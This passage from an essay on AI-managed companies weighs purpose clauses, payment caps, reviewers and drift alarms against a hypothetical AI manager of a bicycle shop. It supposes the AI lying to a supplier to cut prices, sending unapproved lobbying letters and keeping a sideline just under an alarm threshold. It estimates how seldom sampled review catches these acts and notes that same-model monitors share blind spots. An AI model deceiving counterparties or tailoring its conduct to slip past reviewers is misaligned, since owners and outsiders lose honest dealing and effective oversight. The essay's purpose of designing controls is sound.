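But an AI manager hardly needs a lobbyist. It can write 500 personal letters to council members and local newspapers for a few dollars of computing, and the bank would see nothing unusual. The limits therefore have to cover messages as well as money. The letters clearly breach the purpose clause, and the reviewer could find them by searching the mail archive for messages to anyone other than customers and permitted payees. But she would probably search only once a month, and the council might vote before she finds them.

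Finally, the AI falsely tells a supplier that a rival has offered the same helmets for 15% less, and the supplier matches the price on the shop's next two orders. The shop pays $3,400 for each order instead of $4,000, saving $1,200 in total. The supplier is on the list, both payments are below the cap, and buying helmets is within the purpose. The bank sees only two payments that are slightly smaller than usual.

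The lie is in the mail archive, but somebody has to read it and realize it is false. Suppose the reviewer reads a random 1% of the messages. If the AI tells ten such lies a month, her sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one in any given month and about a 70% chance over a year. Even then, she might take the message for ordinary bargaining unless she checked whether the rival had made an offer. The supplier might find out sooner by talking to the rival, and could then sue or stop selling to the shop. Under the Delaware draft, a deceptive trade practice would also be grounds for suspending a company, but the official in charge would first have to hear about it.

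| Act | Who catches it | When | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 bulk order | Supplier | Before the shop owes anything | Several smaller orders, until the reviewer sees the invoices |
| $5,000 loan to the café | Bank | When the AI tries to pay | An inflated payment through a supplier |
| Hiring a lobbyist | Bank | When the AI tries to pay | The AI's own letters, for up to a month |
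| Lying to a supplier | Perhaps the supplier or the reviewer | Months later, if at all | Most of the lies |

The limits work well against payments to the wrong people but badly against dishonesty towards the people the shop is supposed to pay. They are also expensive for a company this small. If the reviewer spends ten hours a month at $100 an hour, she costs $12,000 a year, or 12% of the shop's capital. The trustee in the car-loan example costs $96,000 a year, or about 0.1% of the pool. A reviewer who handled 50 shops with identical limits could charge each one less, and AI could help her read every message rather than 1% of them.

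### Work that consists of decisions

The premise most likely to fail is that the work worth giving to an AI fits inside such limits. A car-loan trust is easy to bound because running it requires almost no decisions. An owner who wanted a company that required no decisions could use a payment schedule and would have little reason to hire an AI manager.

The best argument for the premise is that much useful work is narrow without being trivial. A project company runs a whole power plant under strict covenants, and its managers still make decisions all day. Much of a bicycle shop's work is similar. The AI has to choose stock, set prices, plan staff hours and deal with complaints, and these activities all fit on the page of limits. A better manager could make noticeably more money from the same list of activities.

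But some of the most valuable decisions change what a company does. Suppose the AI notices that customers keep asking for repairs, and works out that a repair service would earn $30,000 a year. The purpose clause covers only sales, so the AI has to ask for approval. A reviewer could easily handle one such request a year, but if the AI has a good idea every day, the reviewer will either hold the business back or start approving requests without reading them properly. The ability to spot new business opportunities is also what turned the garden-furniture company into a lender.

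One reply is to let the AI decide freely within hard financial limits, as the managers of structured investment vehicles did. The shop could then repair bicycles, rent them out or sell coffee, as long as it never borrowed and never put more than $5,000 into a new activity without consent. This works if the worst the company can do is waste money, since its owner can lose no more than $100,000, but not for harm that costs little to cause. The models in the AISI incident didn't need a large budget to target outsiders, and the shop's false story about the helmets cost nothing. So financial limits protect the owner and lenders much better than everyone else.

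Another reply is to split a large organization into several small ones, each with its own limits. Finance already does this on a huge scale. *The Enduring Distinction between Business Entities and Security Interests* (Eldar and Verstein 2019) describes how securitization, investment funds and insurance all divide assets into pools with different risks and put each pool in its own entity.

Dividing an organization into single-purpose companies contains losses well but mostly moves the difficult decisions elsewhere. Suppose the investor's shop grows into a chain of 40, and she splits it up so that one company owns the buildings, another buys the bicycles, a third delivers them, and each shop only sells. Each has a purpose that an outsider could check, and a fire at one shop doesn't bankrupt the others. But someone still has to decide how many bicycles to buy, which shops get them and whether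 to open a 41st. If an AI at the head office makes those decisions, its discretion is as broad as before. If nobody makes them and the companies just trade with each other, the chain loses much of the advantage of being a chain.

The third reply is that the limits could only warn of drift, without preventing it. The AI could start the repair service straight away, but the reviewer would get a notice once anything other than bicycle sales passed 10% of revenue, and the owner would then decide whether that was what she wanted. People would only have to describe the current business and measure how far it has moved, without foreseeing every good idea. False alarms would also take little time to handle. If honest success triggers three notices a year, the reviewer spends perhaps three hours on them, whereas a ban might have kept the shop out of the repair business altogether.

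An alarm comes too late to prevent a single disastrous act, and an AI that knows the threshold could keep a sideline at 9.9%. The alarm also measures what the company sells, not how honestly. Even so, this is the most convincing of the three replies, because it lets the AI use its judgment and still gives the owner a definite time to ask questions. Drift is usually slow, so the owner will often have time to reverse it.

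The alarm also combines well with a few absolute bans. Bans are most needed on acts that are hard to reverse or that weaken the other limits: borrowing, guaranteeing someone else's debts, paying affiliates, switching to a different AI and replacing the reviewer. A company that runs a shop, a warehouse or an apartment building could probably do most of its useful work under the alarm and these bans. A company that exists to find new businesses to enter could not, because its normal operation would constantly set off the alarm.

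### One model, forty shops

Suppose 40 unrelated investors each own one bicycle shop, and all hire the same AI model. Each shop has its own charter, bank account and page of limits, and on paper the shops are unconnected.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate how hard it can be to say who did what in such a case. In their story, a person lets an AI improve their home internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and works with models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and the rest say they stayed within their instructions. Arbel and colleagues separate the question of which human is behind an act from the question of which AIs count as a single actor with stable goals.

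The A-corp uses a digital certificate to answer the question about humans. The company's actions are legally valid only if an AI presents the company's certificate, which can be traced to an identifiable owner. The manager can give other AIs narrower permissions, such as authority to order tires but not to sign a lease. The bicycle shop could use certificates too, since its bank could reject any payment made without one.

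The argument about AIs relies on incentives. An AI manager that wants to protect its company's resources will give power only to other AIs that share its goals, so each company should gradually come to act like a single actor. But if one model manages 40 shops and pursues the same goal in all of them, the actor may be the whole group. Closing one shop for lying to suppliers would then take away a fortieth of the group's resources, and the model would keep managing the other 39 shops.

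The shops could also make the same mistake at the same time. If the AI at every shop decides in the same week that electric bicycles are about to become popular, and each spends $15,000, the group has bet $600,000 without any shop exceeding its weekly cap. The shops could also end up charging the same prices without communicating, because the same model tends to reach the same answer from similar data. If their AIs share a memory, one shop's confidential supplier terms may affect what another shop offers.

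The Delaware draft could give owners a reason to prevent that sharing, because it presumes that a company knows whatever its AI agent knows or could work out. If an agent learned at one shop that a brand's brakes were faulty, an injured customer of another shop could argue that the second shop knew too. The draft defines an agent only as a software system that acts autonomously towards set goals, so it doesn't settle whether 40 copies of a model, each with its own memory, are one agent or 40.

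Using the same model to do the work and to check it is riskier still. If the reviewer's software runs on the model that manages the shops, it may accept the same bad reasons the manager did. Järviniemi and colleagues report a related problem at Anthropic, where an automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have seemed to justify it. A model from a different developer would probably share fewer of these blind spots, though it might still share some.

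A public register could list which model and version manages each company and who can change the model's instructions. Suppliers could then see that 40 apparently independent shops have the same manager and might all cancel their orders on the same day, and a regulator could limit the group as well as each shop. But the shops would be easy to find only if their owners truthfully reported which model they used. Otherwise somebody would have to notice that the shops kept making the same decisions within minutes of each other.
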